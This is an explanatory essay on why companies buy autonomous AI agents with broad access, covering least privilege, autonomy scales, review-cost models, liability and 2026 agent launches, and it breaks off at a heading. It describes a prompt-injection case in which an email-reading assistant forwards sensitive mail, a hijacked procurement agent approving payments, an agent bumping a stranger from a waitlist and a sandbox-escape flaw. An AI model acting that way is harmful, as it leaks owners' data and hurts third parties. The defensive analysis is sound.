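# Buyer demand for autonomous AI agents with broad permissions

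## What buyers are asking for and why it raises a question of responsibility

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions through software tools. A chatbot can draft a reminder about an unpaid bill, while an agent connected to a company's email and ledger can find the bill, send the reminder and record the customer's reply. Companies are paying for agents that do such work with little supervision, and giving them access to email, files, code, databases and money. In March 2026, Axios' *Welcome to the AI agent arms race* reported that Anthropic, Nvidia, Perplexity and others were rushing to release agents for business customers after the success of OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework with few guardrails.

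When one of these agents pays the wrong supplier or deletes the wrong files, several companies were involved. One trained the model, another may have built the product around it, and a third bought the product and decided what it could access. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* observes that most policy debate concerns the model, which is only one part of an agent.

### How an agent works

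Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, reports that Anthropic's Hannah Moran defined agents at a company developer conference as "models using tools in a loop."

The model reads the goal and writes a tool call, a structured request such as "search the mailbox for invoices from March". Ordinary software outside the model carries out the request, using whatever credentials somebody supplied, and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. The model then writes another call, or stops because the task is done or needs a person. Because only the surrounding software accesses the mailbox directly, a company can widen or narrow what an agent can do without changing the model.

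Anthropic gives the example of an employee who asks Claude, its model, to file the receipts from a business trip. Claude transcribes each photo, picks out the vendor and amount, chooses a category and submits the claim. If the expense system flags a hotel charge for exceeding a nightly cap, Claude may ask whether to fetch the expense policy from the shared drive before trying again. Anthropic divides such an agent into four parts: the model, the harness (instructions and guardrails, such as a rule never to submit a claim without confirmation), the tools, and the environment (where the agent runs and which files and systems it can reach). An attacker can exploit even a well-trained model through a careless choice in any of the other three parts.

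Many tools are written for a single system. Computer use is broader because the agent operates a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard, as a person does. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) uses such an agent as its running example, on an ordinary Windows or Mac machine where the agent shares the files, browser and terminal with its user. This appeals to buyers because the agent can work in old accounting software that it could not otherwise access. But it can also do anything the logged-in account can do, unless somebody sets up an account with fewer rights.

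### Autonomy and access

Autonomy is how much an agent does before a person checks or approves its work. Access, or permissions, is what the agent can read, change, delete, send or spend. Feng and colleagues make nearly the same distinction, but they use "agency" for what an agent's tools allow it to do. They describe an agent that runs unsupervised in the background all day but has only a calculator. Another agent may have many tools and still stop to ask its user for direction.

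The most exposed combination, the bottom right cell here, appears in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate wrote in 2026 with cyber security agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

| | Narrow access | Wide access |
|---|---|---|
| Low autonomy | A writing assistant reads the one report its user has open and suggests edits, which the user accepts or rejects. | A coding agent can reach the whole codebase and the live servers, and asks an engineer before each command. |
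| High autonomy | A calculation agent runs unsupervised all day with a calculator as its only tool. | A procurement agent handles approvals and writes to vendors by itself, with broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. |

Product settings often combine access and autonomy in one menu. In Anthropic's apps, a user can set each action to "always allow", "needs approval" or "block". Blocking an action removes access, while requiring approval keeps access but lowers autonomy, because the agent must first show an approval prompt, where a person allows or refuses its next action. A user might let Claude read a calendar freely but require approval for every invitation.

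Computer security has had a rule about access since 1975, when Saltzer and Schroeder set out the principle of least privilege in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, which says that every program and user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason was to limit the damage from an accident or error. The rule also leaves fewer programs to audit when somebody misuses a privilege. They had in mind cases like an airline's human reservation agent, who needs to make and cancel bookings but doesn't need to print the passenger list.

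Least privilege is hard to apply to AI agents because a buyer often cannot tell in advance which files a task will require. The easy answer is standing access, which remains in place whether or not the current task needs it. In the five countries' procurement scenario, the organisation grants broad access "to reduce friction" and evaluates the permissions only once, at deployment. Saltzer and Schroeder did not treat their principles as absolute. They saw a violation as a symptom of potential trouble that designers should review and then either account for or dismiss as unimportant. On that reading, a buyer who exceeds least privilege has not necessarily done wrong but should be able to explain why.

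Least privilege does not cover how long an agent may run unchecked. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, has since added a principle of "least agency". TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* summarises this as granting only the minimum autonomy that safe, bounded tasks require.

### A scale of autonomy

Engineers have graded automation for decades, beginning with a ten-level scale for remotely operated undersea machines. Feng and colleagues propose five levels for AI agents and name each after the role left to the user. They take one request, for a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022, and run it through all five levels with the same model and tools.

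- Level 1, operator: the user plans and does the research, and the agent suggests search terms or summarises a page when called on.
- Level 2, collaborator: the two share out the work, and the user can edit the agent's output or take over at any moment.
- Level 3, consultant: the agent leads and asks the user for preferences and expertise. The user can pause it and request changes but may have no way to take the controls.
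- Level 4, approver: the agent turns to the user only when it gets stuck, needs a password or is about to do something consequential.
- Level 5, observer: the agent delivers the finished report. The user can read its logs and press an emergency off-switch.

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses the scale to sort the agents that companies build for themselves. The model and tools stay the same throughout the example, so someone has to choose the level. Feng and colleagues assign that choice to developers. The five countries' agencies say that system designers or operators, never the agent, should decide when an agent needs human approval. Including operators gives the buyer a role in the decision. The nominal level can also overstate human oversight. Feng and colleagues worry about "rubber stamping" at level 4, and a person who approves requests without reading them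 has in effect moved the agent to level 5.

### A test for unnecessary autonomy

Unnecessary autonomy is autonomy or access that a buyer could remove without losing the task's value, where the harm this is likely to prevent outweighs the added staff time, delay and set-up. A buyer can apply this test to one permission, or one unchecked step, at a time.

OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* describes a case to which this test can be applied. (Excessive agency ranks third on the organisation's 2026 list of risks, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications*.) An assistant summarises a person's incoming mail, using a plugin that can also send mail. An attacker writes an email containing instructions aimed at the model (prompt injection), and the assistant searches the inbox for sensitive material and forwards it. OWASP lists three fixes: install a plugin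 that can only read mail, sign in to the mail service with read-only rights, or make the person press "send" on every message. The assistant can summarise mail without being able to send it, so by the test that permission was unnecessary. An agent whose job is to answer mail does need it, which leaves only the manual "send" button as a safeguard, and that requires somebody's attention on every message.

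Whether an agent needs the autonomy a buyer asks for depends largely on how the buyer describes the task. If the task is "handle invoices without staff", every human check defeats it, so no amount of autonomy counts as unnecessary. The test of necessity only works if the buyer defines the task by its output, which here is paying suppliers correctly and on time, and counts the wages saved with the other costs.

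### One invoice agent with three sets of permissions

Consider a company that wants an agent to match supplier invoices to orders and payments.

With read-only access, the agent can flag duplicates, wrong totals and unpaid invoices. The company saves the hours a clerk would spend searching, though the clerk still makes every correction. The company mainly exposes confidential information, such as prices, bank details and the names of its suppliers. If the agent can't send anything out, a malicious invoice can do little more than cause a false match.

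Permission to edit records also saves retyping. Microsoft's *FAQ for Payables Agent* describes a product close to this, which watches a mailbox for PDF invoices, extracts the figures, matches the vendor, suggests accounts and creates a draft. A person must approve any new vendor and any conversion of a draft into a purchase invoice, and the buyer's administrator chooses the permission sets that limit what the agent can see and change. An agent with freer editing rights could put a fraudster's account number in a supplier's file, and an employee could later pay that account in good faith. The company can reverse an edit if it notices in time, but the employee may be checking the payment against the altered record.

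An agent with permission to pay removes the last step that waits for a person, so invoices clear overnight and the company can catch early-payment discounts. Such products are on sale. SAP's *Autonomous Finance* lists an agent that processes payment requests from documents and emails and initiates payments. With this permission, an agent's mistake can send money out of the company. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, argue that irreversible tasks, such as sending an email, need stricter controls than reversible ones, such as drafting it. Accountants reached a similar view through the separation of duties. A typical finance policy, Atlantic Cape Community College's *Segregation of Duties*, has separate people authorise a transaction, record it, reconcile it and hold the asset. An agent that both edits the ledger and pays from it combines jobs that the policy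 separates. In the procurement scenario, an attacker who takes over one minor tool inherits the agent's privileges, alters contracts and approves payments, and the logs look normal because a trusted agent took every action.

A buyer can let an agent make payments and still require a person to approve some of them. Suppose a clerk costs $40 an hour and takes three minutes to check a payment, so each check costs $2. If a bad $5,000 payment can't be recovered, checking pays for itself when it prevents more than one such loss per 2,500 payments. For $100 invoices, it would have to prevent more than one per 50. A sensible buyer might therefore let the agent pay small bills to known suppliers, cap the daily total, and send everything else to a person. This calculation holds only if the person actually checks each payment, and Anthropic concedes that users sometimes tune out repeated prompts.

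### Who stands where in the chain

A lab is a company, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google or Meta, that trains frontier AI models. A product builder, such as the coding company Cursor, turns a lab's model into an agent by adding a harness and tools, and some labs do this themselves. The buyer, often called the deployer in law, is the organisation that pays for the agent and uses it. A third party is someone who neither sold the agent nor chose to use it but is harmed by it. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described a small example in August, in which an AI assistant booking gym classes for its user removed another customer from a waiting list.

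The lab, the product builder and the buyer each control part of what an agent does. The lab influences how readily the model stops to ask. The product builder chooses which tools are available and their default settings. The buyer connects their own mailbox and bank account, and is usually the only one who knows what is in them. Anthropic tells customers that its safeguards are no guarantee and that they should think carefully about the tools, data and permissions they provide. That advice is sound, and it also shifts some of the responsibility to the customer.

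What the buyer wants the agent for matters as much as the agent's settings. If a company buys an agent to assist a clerk, the clerk still opens the invoices, knows which supplier always bills late, and notices an odd account number during ordinary work, so the company gets that check without paying for it separately. If the agent replaces the clerk, the company loses the check unless it budgets for a new one, and each new check reduces the savings that justified the purchase. Sellers openly advertise reduced human involvement. SAP's *Autonomous Finance*, for example, offers an invoicing assistant to "eliminate or minimize human intervention" in invoice processing and payment scheduling.

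A company can have one person supervise many agents, but only up to a limit. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the management term "span of control", the number of workers one manager can effectively oversee, and ask how many agents a human expert can watch without excessive fatigue or too many errors. Replacing a clerk with an agent is not always more dangerous, since clerks make mistakes too, and Feng and colleagues acknowledge that human intervention can make the result worse when the material is too complex for the person to follow. But a buyer who removes the clerk needs some evidence that doing so is not more dangerous in their case.

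### Two questions

When an agent accidentally causes harm, is a buyer who granted it more autonomy or access than the task needed partly responsible? Answering that requires evidence from particular incidents, including what the agent could reach, who granted the access, what the buyer knew, and whether narrower permissions would have prevented the harm. Brooke Johnson, chief legal officer of the software company Ivanti, told Axios that companies will answer for their agents as they do for their employees. That is one lawyer's forecast, and it leaves open how much of the blame the lab and the product builder should carry.

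The other question is whether buyers' demand speeds up the race among labs to release more autonomous products before their rivals do, and whether buyers share responsibility if it does. Accident reports can't settle this, because the answer requires evidence about when labs release products, where their revenue comes from, and what they would have released had their customers been more cautious. Nobody can observe the last of these directly. Sellers may also influence buyers. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told a conference in March 2026 that "every single company" needs an OpenClaw strategy, the same week Nvidia introduced services to go with OpenClaw.

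A buyer's influence on what AI labs build can differ from the risk that its own agents will cause harm. A large bank that strictly limits its agents to the permissions they need may never have an accident, but its payments may still reward whichever lab ships the most autonomous product. A small firm that gives an agent its bank login can ruin a supplier without affecting any lab's plans.

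## The economic case for agents that act without asking

Buyers can push labs towards autonomy only if they prefer software that acts to software that advises. Writers on AI argued about this years before companies could buy either. In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that advanced AI could work like Google Maps, which compares routes, displays the best one and leaves the driving to a person. He called such an AI a tool, as opposed to an agent, and expected it to be extremely useful and far safer. If he was right, companies can get most of AI's value while a person still takes every action.

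### Gwern's argument for agents

Gwern Branwen (2016) quotes Karnofsky's proposal at length in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* and rejects it, starting from what customers pay for. Drivers want to reach their destination more than they want good directions, and investors want profits more than stock tips. Advice is valuable because somebody acts on it, so software that also takes the action is worth more, provided it acts well enough.

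Agents that act without asking are also faster. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, speeding up one part of a process helps less as the other parts take up more of the total time. If a person accounts for half the time a trading system takes to decide, no improvement to the software can make the system more than twice as fast. A clerk who takes three minutes to check a payment can clear only 20 an hour, however quickly an agent prepares them. The better the software gets, the more a company gains by removing the person. Gwern thinks this gain may justify using an agent that is worse than the person in many other ways.

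Meanwhile, the human reviewer contributes less. In "advanced chess", where a person and a chess program play as a team, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. From about 2007, teams increasingly won because the opposing player made a mistake, even a misclick, that their program could exploit. People who mostly approve a machine's choices also lose the skill to judge them. Once reviewers cause more errors than they prevent, removing them improves quality and saves money.

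Gwern also argues that agents will be more capable than tools, because software that can choose which data to study and which experiments to run learns more than software that only receives data. The Go program AlphaGo reached professional level by predicting human moves, and became superhuman by playing against itself. Gwern adds a "trivial proof" that an agent can match any tool, since it can always choose to only talk, and can beat the tool whenever acting helps.

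The argument about learning applies more to training than to use. A lab can let a model practise actions in a simulation and then sell it in a product that asks for approval before doing anything. The argument therefore helps explain why labs train agents, but it isn't a reason for buyers to turn off approval prompts. The trivial proof considers what an agent can do but not the risk. In OWASP's email example, the assistant that could send mail could do everything a read-only one could, but it could also leak the inbox.

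Agents that act without asking also save time, which matters only where delay is expensive. An agent that repairs software in 200 steps, each depending on the last, loses most of its speed if it waits for a person every time. An invoice due in 30 days can wait until the afternoon for approval, and checking it costs the company only the clerk's wages. Gwern accepts that regulation, fear of rare disasters and worry about many systems failing together could slow or even stop adoption, and predicts only that there will always be pressure to adopt autonomous agents.

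### Drexler's argument for bounded services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, argued that people value AI for particular services, such as driving a car or designing a spacecraft, and that no single service needs every ability. Developers can therefore meet demand with many systems, each with a limited purpose, scope of action, budget and set of permitted side effects. He saw surprisingly little practical reason to build a single self-improving agent with open-ended goals instead. The services he described can include agents, as long as their tasks have limits.

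Drexler expected competition to keep these systems narrow. A developer who optimises a system hard for one task strips out whatever that task doesn't need, because wasted effort costs money. He also didn't think human oversight had to be expensive. A system can learn to predict which actions would worry people, and ask only when it expects concern and is unsure of approval. If thousands of copies learn from the same answers, each user answers fewer questions. In design work, finding out what the client wants is part of the job, so oversight adds value there. In a later essay, Drexler gives the example of travel planning, where software proposes and advises, and the bounded task is making the reservations.

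Drexler concedes that speed is sometimes decisive, and he expects competition to favour direct AI control in missile defence and financial trading. Gwern agrees about trading. Drexler puts national strategy at the other extreme, because a system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, and leaders lose little by taking time to choose. Most of the work companies buy agents for falls between these extremes. Paying a supplier is much less urgent than intercepting a missile, but finance directors don't want to deliberate over every payment. For work like this, Drexler's case depends heavily on software being able to pick out the few actions worth asking about.

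### The dispute and the products of 2026

Gwern and Drexler can both find support in what companies now sell. Companies sell agents that act, as Gwern expected. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which warns against superintelligent AI, attributes the labs' push for agents to business sense and to what users want. This is a critic's account of the labs' motives, though, not a measure of demand. In *My agents are working. Are yours?* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark credits Drexler with foreseeing that people would first meet powerful AI as a set of interacting services rather than as one inscrutable independent agent. Clark's title still calls the products "agents", which shows how easily they fit both descriptions. Drexler's own *Framework for a Hypercapable World* (2026) claims that "agentic" workflows organise work on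 set tasks without autonomously pursuing goals.

Drexler seems largely right about bounded services, since Microsoft's payables agent and SAP's payment agent each do a limited job. But Microsoft's agent waits for a person to approve a new vendor, while SAP's can initiate payments. A limited task can still go ahead without anyone checking it, so Gwern could also be right that buyers will remove the approvals.

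The way companies now build agents also weakens one of Drexler's premises. He expected developers to save money by making each system narrow. Many of today's agents run on one general model, and much of the narrowing comes from permissions that somebody has to set. Working out those permissions takes staff time, so narrowing an agent now adds to the buyer's costs.

### A model of when review pays

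How much a buyer will pay to have an agent's actions reviewed depends on who would bear the loss from a harmful one. A small model with invented numbers illustrates this. Suppose a person can review an agent's actions at a cost of c per action, including wages and delay. Each action is harmful with probability p, and a harmful action causes a loss of L. The reviewer catches a share q of the harmful actions. The buyer bears a share s of any loss, and customers, suppliers or other third parties bear the rest.

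Reviewing one action prevents an expected loss of qpL. If everyone's losses count, review is worth its cost, c, when qpL exceeds c. The buyer bears only a share, s, of that loss, so review is worth the cost to the buyer only when qpsL exceeds c.

Suppose 1 in 10,000 agent actions causes a $500,000 loss, human review prevents half of these losses, and each review costs $5. Review is then worth $25 per action to society, five times its cost. But if the buyer bears only 10% of the losses, review is worth $2.50 to the buyer, who drops it because it costs more than that. The buyer would keep review only if it bore more than 20% of the losses.

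Now suppose the buyer can instead narrow the agent's access for $2 per action, which cuts the loss from a harmful action by 90%. This is worth $45 per action to society and $4.50 to the buyer, so the buyer keeps the restriction. The table shows the cost of each control plus the expected loss that remains.

| Controls | Cost per action to society | Cost per action to the buyer |
|---|---|---|
| None | $50.00 | $5.00 |
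| Review only | $30.00 | $7.50 |
| Narrow access only | $7.00 | $2.50 |
| Both | $9.50 | $7.25 |

With these numbers, the buyer's cheapest option is also the cheapest for society. Once the agent has narrow access, review costs $5 and prevents only another $2.50 of expected loss. So a buyer who stops checking an agent's actions isn't necessarily reckless, and much depends on what the agent can access.

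The buyer's interests differ from society's when narrowing the agent's access is harder. Suppose narrowing access costs $10 per action, perhaps because the agent keeps stopping for lack of a permission. Doing so is still worth $45 to society, but the buyer now uses neither control, since each would cost the buyer more than it saves. Other people then bear an expected loss of $45 every time the agent acts.

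Gwern's and Drexler's arguments both fit into this model. Where delay is expensive, c is high. As agents improve, p falls, and when it reaches 1 in 50,000, review without narrowed access only breaks even for society. If the agent is safer still, even a buyer who bore every loss should stop reviewing. Drexler's selective questions lower the average cost of review. If software could flag the 5% of actions that contain 80% of the harmful ones, reviewing only those would cost an average of 25 cents per action and prevent $20 of expected loss. The buyer's share of that saving is $2, so even a buyer who had dropped blanket review would pay for selective review. Experiments would need to test the assumption that reviewers catch half of the harmful actions they see.

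### Losses that fall on other people

When an agent deletes its owner's database, s is close to 1, so the model predicts that buyers will protect their own property better than other people's. If a company drops a cheap check on its own data, there must be another explanation. The company may have misjudged the risk, or the manager who gets credit for the savings may not be held responsible for the loss.

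For harm to third parties, s depends on law, contracts and lost business. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005) discusses the "judgment-proof" problem, in which an injurer can't pay for all the harm it does. A firm with $50,000 in assets can pay at most a tenth of a $500,000 loss, whatever a court orders.

Victims may also struggle to show who caused the harm. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an agent's purchase order that affects the vendor, a rival, a manufacturer and possibly workers' safety, though none of these parties agreed to let the agent buy anything. The vendor's web page, the search that retrieved it, the model that followed it, the agent's permission to buy and the schedule that let the order repeat may all have contributed to a bad order. Without a record linking decisions to actions, nobody can divide the loss among those responsible, and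 whoever bought the agent can expect to pay less of it.

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, apply similar reasoning to the whole economy. In their model, computing power steadily lowers the cost of automating a task. Checking the work costs more when the checker's wage is higher or when it takes longer to tell whether the work was good, and less when the checker has more experience. A firm checks a task only if this cost fits its checking budget. They note that the first AI products to spread widely produced chat, images and short pieces of code, which a person can check in seconds. Longer and riskier tasks take more checking, and people don't get faster as computers do. As a result, more and more work becomes cheap to automate but too expensive to check, until deploying unverified agents is "privately rational".

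Catalini and colleagues argue that if agents take over junior work, fewer people will gain the experience needed to check it, so review may get more expensive over time. Buyers may turn to AI reviewers instead, since even one that costs 5 cents and catches only 10% of harmful actions would save the buyer in the example 50 cents. But an AI reviewer can miss the same mistakes as the agent it checks, they warn, leading the company to trust the agent more than it should. They derive these results from assumed cost curves, so the paper explains a tendency but doesn't show how far it has gone. They propose making firms bear more of the losses, which means raising s in the simple model, so that firms will spend more on checking.

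### How carefully and how often

Safeguards on each action don't address how many actions an agent takes. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, distinguished the care people take in a risky activity from how much of it they do. In his driving example, a negligence rule makes drivers pay for an accident only if they were careless. They drive carefully to avoid paying, but they still drive too much because they don't pay for accidents they cause despite taking care. Under strict liability, drivers pay for every accident they cause, so they also have a reason to skip trips they would otherwise take on a whim.

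Suppose someone does a risky activity z times, gains b(z) in total, and each time spends x on care and causes an expected harm of h. Society does best when b(z) − z(x + h) is as large as possible. A careful person under a negligence rule instead maximises b(z) − zx, so they repeat the activity until one more repetition is worth only x.

In the example above, a buyer with narrow access spends $2 per action on care and leaves $5 of expected loss. Suppose this counts as careful enough under the law, so the buyer pays for none of the remaining loss. If an action saves $4 of staff time, the buyer takes it and gains $2, while other people lose $5 on average. Agents make this problem larger because repeating an action costs so little. A company that increases from 1,000 actions a day to 100,000, with the same safeguards on each, goes from one harmful action every ten days to ten a day, though someone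 reviewing its permissions one at a time could find nothing wrong.

### From buyers to labs

Shavell extends the driving example to taxis. If careful taxi drivers don't pay for the injuries they cause to pedestrians, competition keeps that cost out of the fare, and passengers take too many rides. In the same way, if the price of an agent leaves out the cost of harm to third parties, companies will use agents more than they should, and labs will earn more from autonomy than it is worth to society.

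Labs can also end up testing agents for less time when buyers bear only part of the losses the agents cause. Suppose one more month of testing would halve the chance that an agent takes a harmful action, and a newer model will replace the agent in twelve months whether or not the lab waits. Each action saves the buyer $10, net of the cost of narrowing access, and causes an expected loss of $5, or $2.50 with the extra testing. If a buyer runs one action a month while the agent is available, society gains $60 over the year if the lab releases the agent now and $82.50 if it waits. A buyer who bears 10% of the losses gains $114 from immediate release and $107.25 from waiting, so it prefers immediate release. Buyers prefer to wait only if they bear more than about 31% of the losses.

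Even buyers who bear all the losses can reward caution only if they can recognise it. Shavell gives the example of restaurants that are not liable for food poisoning. If diners know the average risk but can't tell which kitchens are clean, a restaurant that spends more on hygiene can't charge more for its meals, so it has no reason to spend the money. A lab that tests for an extra month has a similar problem if customers can't distinguish its agent from a rival's. Independent test results, or accident records for each product, would let a careful lab show that its agent is safer and charge more for it. Shavell also suggests that customers who know they can't judge the risk might insist on a guarantee. The seller would then pay for the losses and have its own reason to prevent them. Better information isn't enough to prevent harm to third parties, because a buyer who knows the exact risk still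 considers only its own share of the losses.

Impatient buyers put far more pressure on a lab to shorten testing when a rival offers a comparable agent. Another month of testing costs the lab a month of sales if its customers would wait, but it could cost a year of sales if they would sign year-long contracts with the rival instead.

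## What the record of product releases shows about demand

If impatient customers push labs to release agents sooner, labs should release agents soon after customers show interest or a rival releases one. Release dates are only a rough test of this, because labs also hurry to impress investors and pursue their own research goals, and either motive could produce the same dates.

### The early agents

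Anthropic released computer use in October 2024 as a test version for software developers. The company wanted developers' feedback, warned that the feature was clumsy and error-prone, and advised starting with low-risk tasks. Fortune (2026) credits Anthropic with pioneering agents that can use a computer. OpenAI followed in January 2025 with Operator, which worked inside a web browser. It handed control to the user to enter passwords and card details, and asked for approval before placing an order. At first OpenAI offered it only to American subscribers paying $200 a month.

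In July 2025 OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, which combined research tools with the ability to control a browser. It could book restaurants, shop and draw up lists of job candidates, according to The Guardian's *OpenAI launches personal assistant capable of controlling files and web browsers* (2025). OpenAI did not include the European Union in the launch and acknowledged that the product carried "more risks".

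Few consumers used these products. Tech Brew's *The race to create the new, safer OpenClaw* gives figures from March 2026. Comet, a browser with a built-in agent from the search company Perplexity, had peaked at 2.8 million weekly users, while ChatGPT had 900 million. ChatGPT's own browser agent had reportedly dropped below 1 million. Walmart pulled back from an experiment that let shoppers buy inside ChatGPT, because shoppers completed purchases there at about a third of the rate on Walmart's own site. Existing consumer demand can't explain why labs kept building agents, and they seem to have been counting on future customers.

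Programmers were keener on agents, and in their case demand came before the product. Anthropic launched Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software, in 2025, and users soon gave it work unrelated to code, which Anthropic hadn't planned. Anthropic cited this use as its reason for building Claude Cowork, a product for everyone else that Axios describes as working directly with a user's files and tools. When Anthropic released Cowork in January 2026, users chose which folders it could open, and the company warned that it could delete files if it misread an instruction.

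### OpenClaw

The closest thing to a natural experiment came from outside the AI labs, when Peter Steinberger, an Austrian software developer, built OpenClaw and gave it away. Most agents start when somebody types a request and stop when they finish it, but OpenClaw keeps running. At regular intervals it checks its task list, then acts if anything needs doing or waits for the next check. NVIDIA's blog series *Nemotron Labs* calls this a heartbeat. OpenClaw contacts its owner only when it needs a human decision. People run it on their own computers and talk to it through WhatsApp or Telegram. Tech Brew describes it as giving a model full control of a computer, with no guardrails by default.

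In January 2026 OpenClaw passed 100,000 stars on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and "star" the projects they like. It drew more than 2 million visitors in one week. By March it had over 250,000 stars and had taken 60 days to overtake React, a popular toolkit for building web pages, as the site's most-starred software project.

OpenClaw had no sales force, yet it attracted more excitement than products from OpenAI and Perplexity, which had far more money behind them. Its popularity is therefore good evidence that many people wanted an agent that would act on its own. It is weaker evidence that they wanted one without safeguards, because OpenClaw was also free, worked through apps that people already had open, and could use cheap models. Stars are also an imperfect measure of demand, since many people who star a project never install it.

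One early OpenClaw user wanted an autonomous agent with more limited access. *OpenClaw’s ChatGPT moment sparks concern that AI models are becoming commodities* (Vanian, 2026) describes Gavriel Cohen, an Israeli developer who ran an AI marketing agency and hoped to use OpenClaw for client management and finance. Cohen found that it couldn't tell one WhatsApp group from another, so a colleague who asked whether he was free one afternoon might learn from the agent that he was taking his daughter to ballet. He spent a few days building his own version, NanoClaw, which kept his personal messages separate from his work chats, and released it at the end of January. It spread quickly among developers, and Cohen and his brother closed the agency to build a company around it.

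Most of the enthusiasm came from individuals. Vanian describes developers and hobbyists running agents at home on Mac Minis, and people queuing at the Beijing headquarters of Baidu, a Chinese technology company, to have OpenClaw installed on their laptops. Many large companies worried about letting hundreds or thousands of such assistants into their internal data. Jay Goldberg, a Wall Street analyst, liked the idea of an agent that would read his children's school emails, but he called OpenClaw "incredibly insecure" and wanted to understand it better before relying on it. The OpenClaw episode is therefore mainly evidence of what individuals wanted, and much weaker evidence of what a finance department would pay for.

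### Which responses OpenClaw caused

The rush to answer OpenClaw that Axios reported looks more mixed company by company.

| Company | What it had done by late March 2026 | Link to OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Introduced NemoClaw, which installs OpenClaw with tighter security settings | Certain, since the product contains OpenClaw |
| OpenAI | Hired Steinberger in February to work on personal agents, and promised to support OpenClaw as an open-source project | Certain for the hiring, but OpenAI already sold agents |
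| Perplexity | Announced a business version of its Computer agent and previewed one that runs on a Mac with access to local files | Strong, since it advertised itself as a safer alternative, but it was extending an existing product |
| Anthropic | Added a way to start Cowork tasks from a phone (Dispatch), then let Claude control a Mac's mouse, keyboard and screen | Plausible for the timing, but computer use dates from 2024 |
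| Meta | Bought Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and hired the team behind an agent start-up | Plausible |
| Snowflake | Released Project SnowWork, an autonomous platform for office tasks | Unclear beyond the resemblance |
| Google | Moved the team behind its browser agent, Project Mariner, towards coding agents | Weak |

Only Nvidia's product could not have existed without OpenClaw. OpenClaw, a free agent, came out before Anthropic's Cowork, but according to Axios, the attention Cowork drew led more people to OpenClaw. Anthropic then added features that resembled OpenClaw's.

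The speed of these responses is weaker evidence that companies had already planned them than it would have been a few years ago, when nobody could build a reliable agent in a month. Cohen built NanoClaw in days with the help of Claude Code, and a large company can presumably do the same, though testing the result takes longer. Most likely, OpenClaw led companies to bring forward and repackage agents they would have built anyway.

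The companies that responded most directly to OpenClaw all advertised more safety than it offered. NemoClaw runs OpenClaw inside a sandbox, a sealed-off environment that limits what the agent can reach. Perplexity pitched security to businesses. Gael Breton, co-founder of the marketing site Authority Hacker, called Dispatch "OpenClaw for grown-ups" and estimated that it did 90% of what OpenClaw does, and far more securely. These companies evidently thought that business customers wanted the autonomy but would not accept the risk. If they were right, demand sped up the release of autonomous products and pushed their makers to add safeguards.

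### Muse

Meta released Muse, a personal agent for the general public, on 8 September 2026. In *Introducing Muse* (2026), the company promises an agent that can send email, book travel, fill in forms, negotiate on its owner's behalf and keep working after the owner closes the app. Muse needs a great deal of access to do this, and SiliconANGLE's *Meta debuts its ‘secure by design’ personal AI agent Muse* (2026) lists email, calendar, financial, health and smart-home accounts among those Muse connects to.

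Muse shipped with more limits than OpenClaw. Each user's agent runs on its own virtual machine, a simulated computer in Meta's data centres. A separate program called Sentinel checks whatever the agent tries to send to the internet, and can allow it, block it or ask the user. Muse asks before sending an email or buying something, pays with a single-use card number, and never sees the user's passwords. Users can let it read mail but not send it. Meta chose not to require approval for every small step. Its executives worried that people would start approving requests by reflex, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026).

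Meta was open about Muse's risks. In *How We Built Safety Into Muse*, Sheasha (2026), the vice-president responsible, writes that Muse "can and will still make mistakes" and that attackers will sometimes target it through the data it reads. Meta staff had given early versions their own inboxes and let them run unattended, which "didn't always work out as planned". The company offered up to $300,000 for reports of serious security flaws.

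It is hard to say whether OpenClaw led to Muse. SiliconANGLE describes Muse both as long in the works and as an effort to compete with OpenClaw. Sheasha dates the work to early 2026, when OpenClaw became popular, so either could have come first. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026) notes that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had also been talking about personal agents on earnings calls. A chief executive who has promised investors a product has a reason to release it whatever customers want.

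There is better evidence that Meta was in a hurry. *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse ‘VM Escape’ Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch* (Koebler, 2026) draws on internal posts and an unnamed Meta source. In the weeks before the launch, engineers found flaws that could have let a Muse user break out of the virtual machine, and at least one might have exposed sensitive company databases. The problem reached Zuckerberg. A repair effort began on 27 August, less than two weeks before the launch. Meta executives later wrote that it took a "handful of weeks and weekends", so some of the work probably continued after the launch. The source complained of "half-baked protections being rushed out to enable the launch" and said managers wanted fixes that wouldn't delay the release.

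The complaint comes from one anonymous employee, and Koebler points out that a late security push isn't unusual before a major launch. A Meta spokesperson said the company was proud of its work to make Muse safe. But if the account is right, Meta treated the launch date as fixed and fitted the security work around it. Muse was a new consumer product that most people would use for free, so Meta can't have fixed the date to satisfy buyers with signed contracts. It may still have been rushing to reach consumers before a rival did.

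### Dots and the model OpenAI held back

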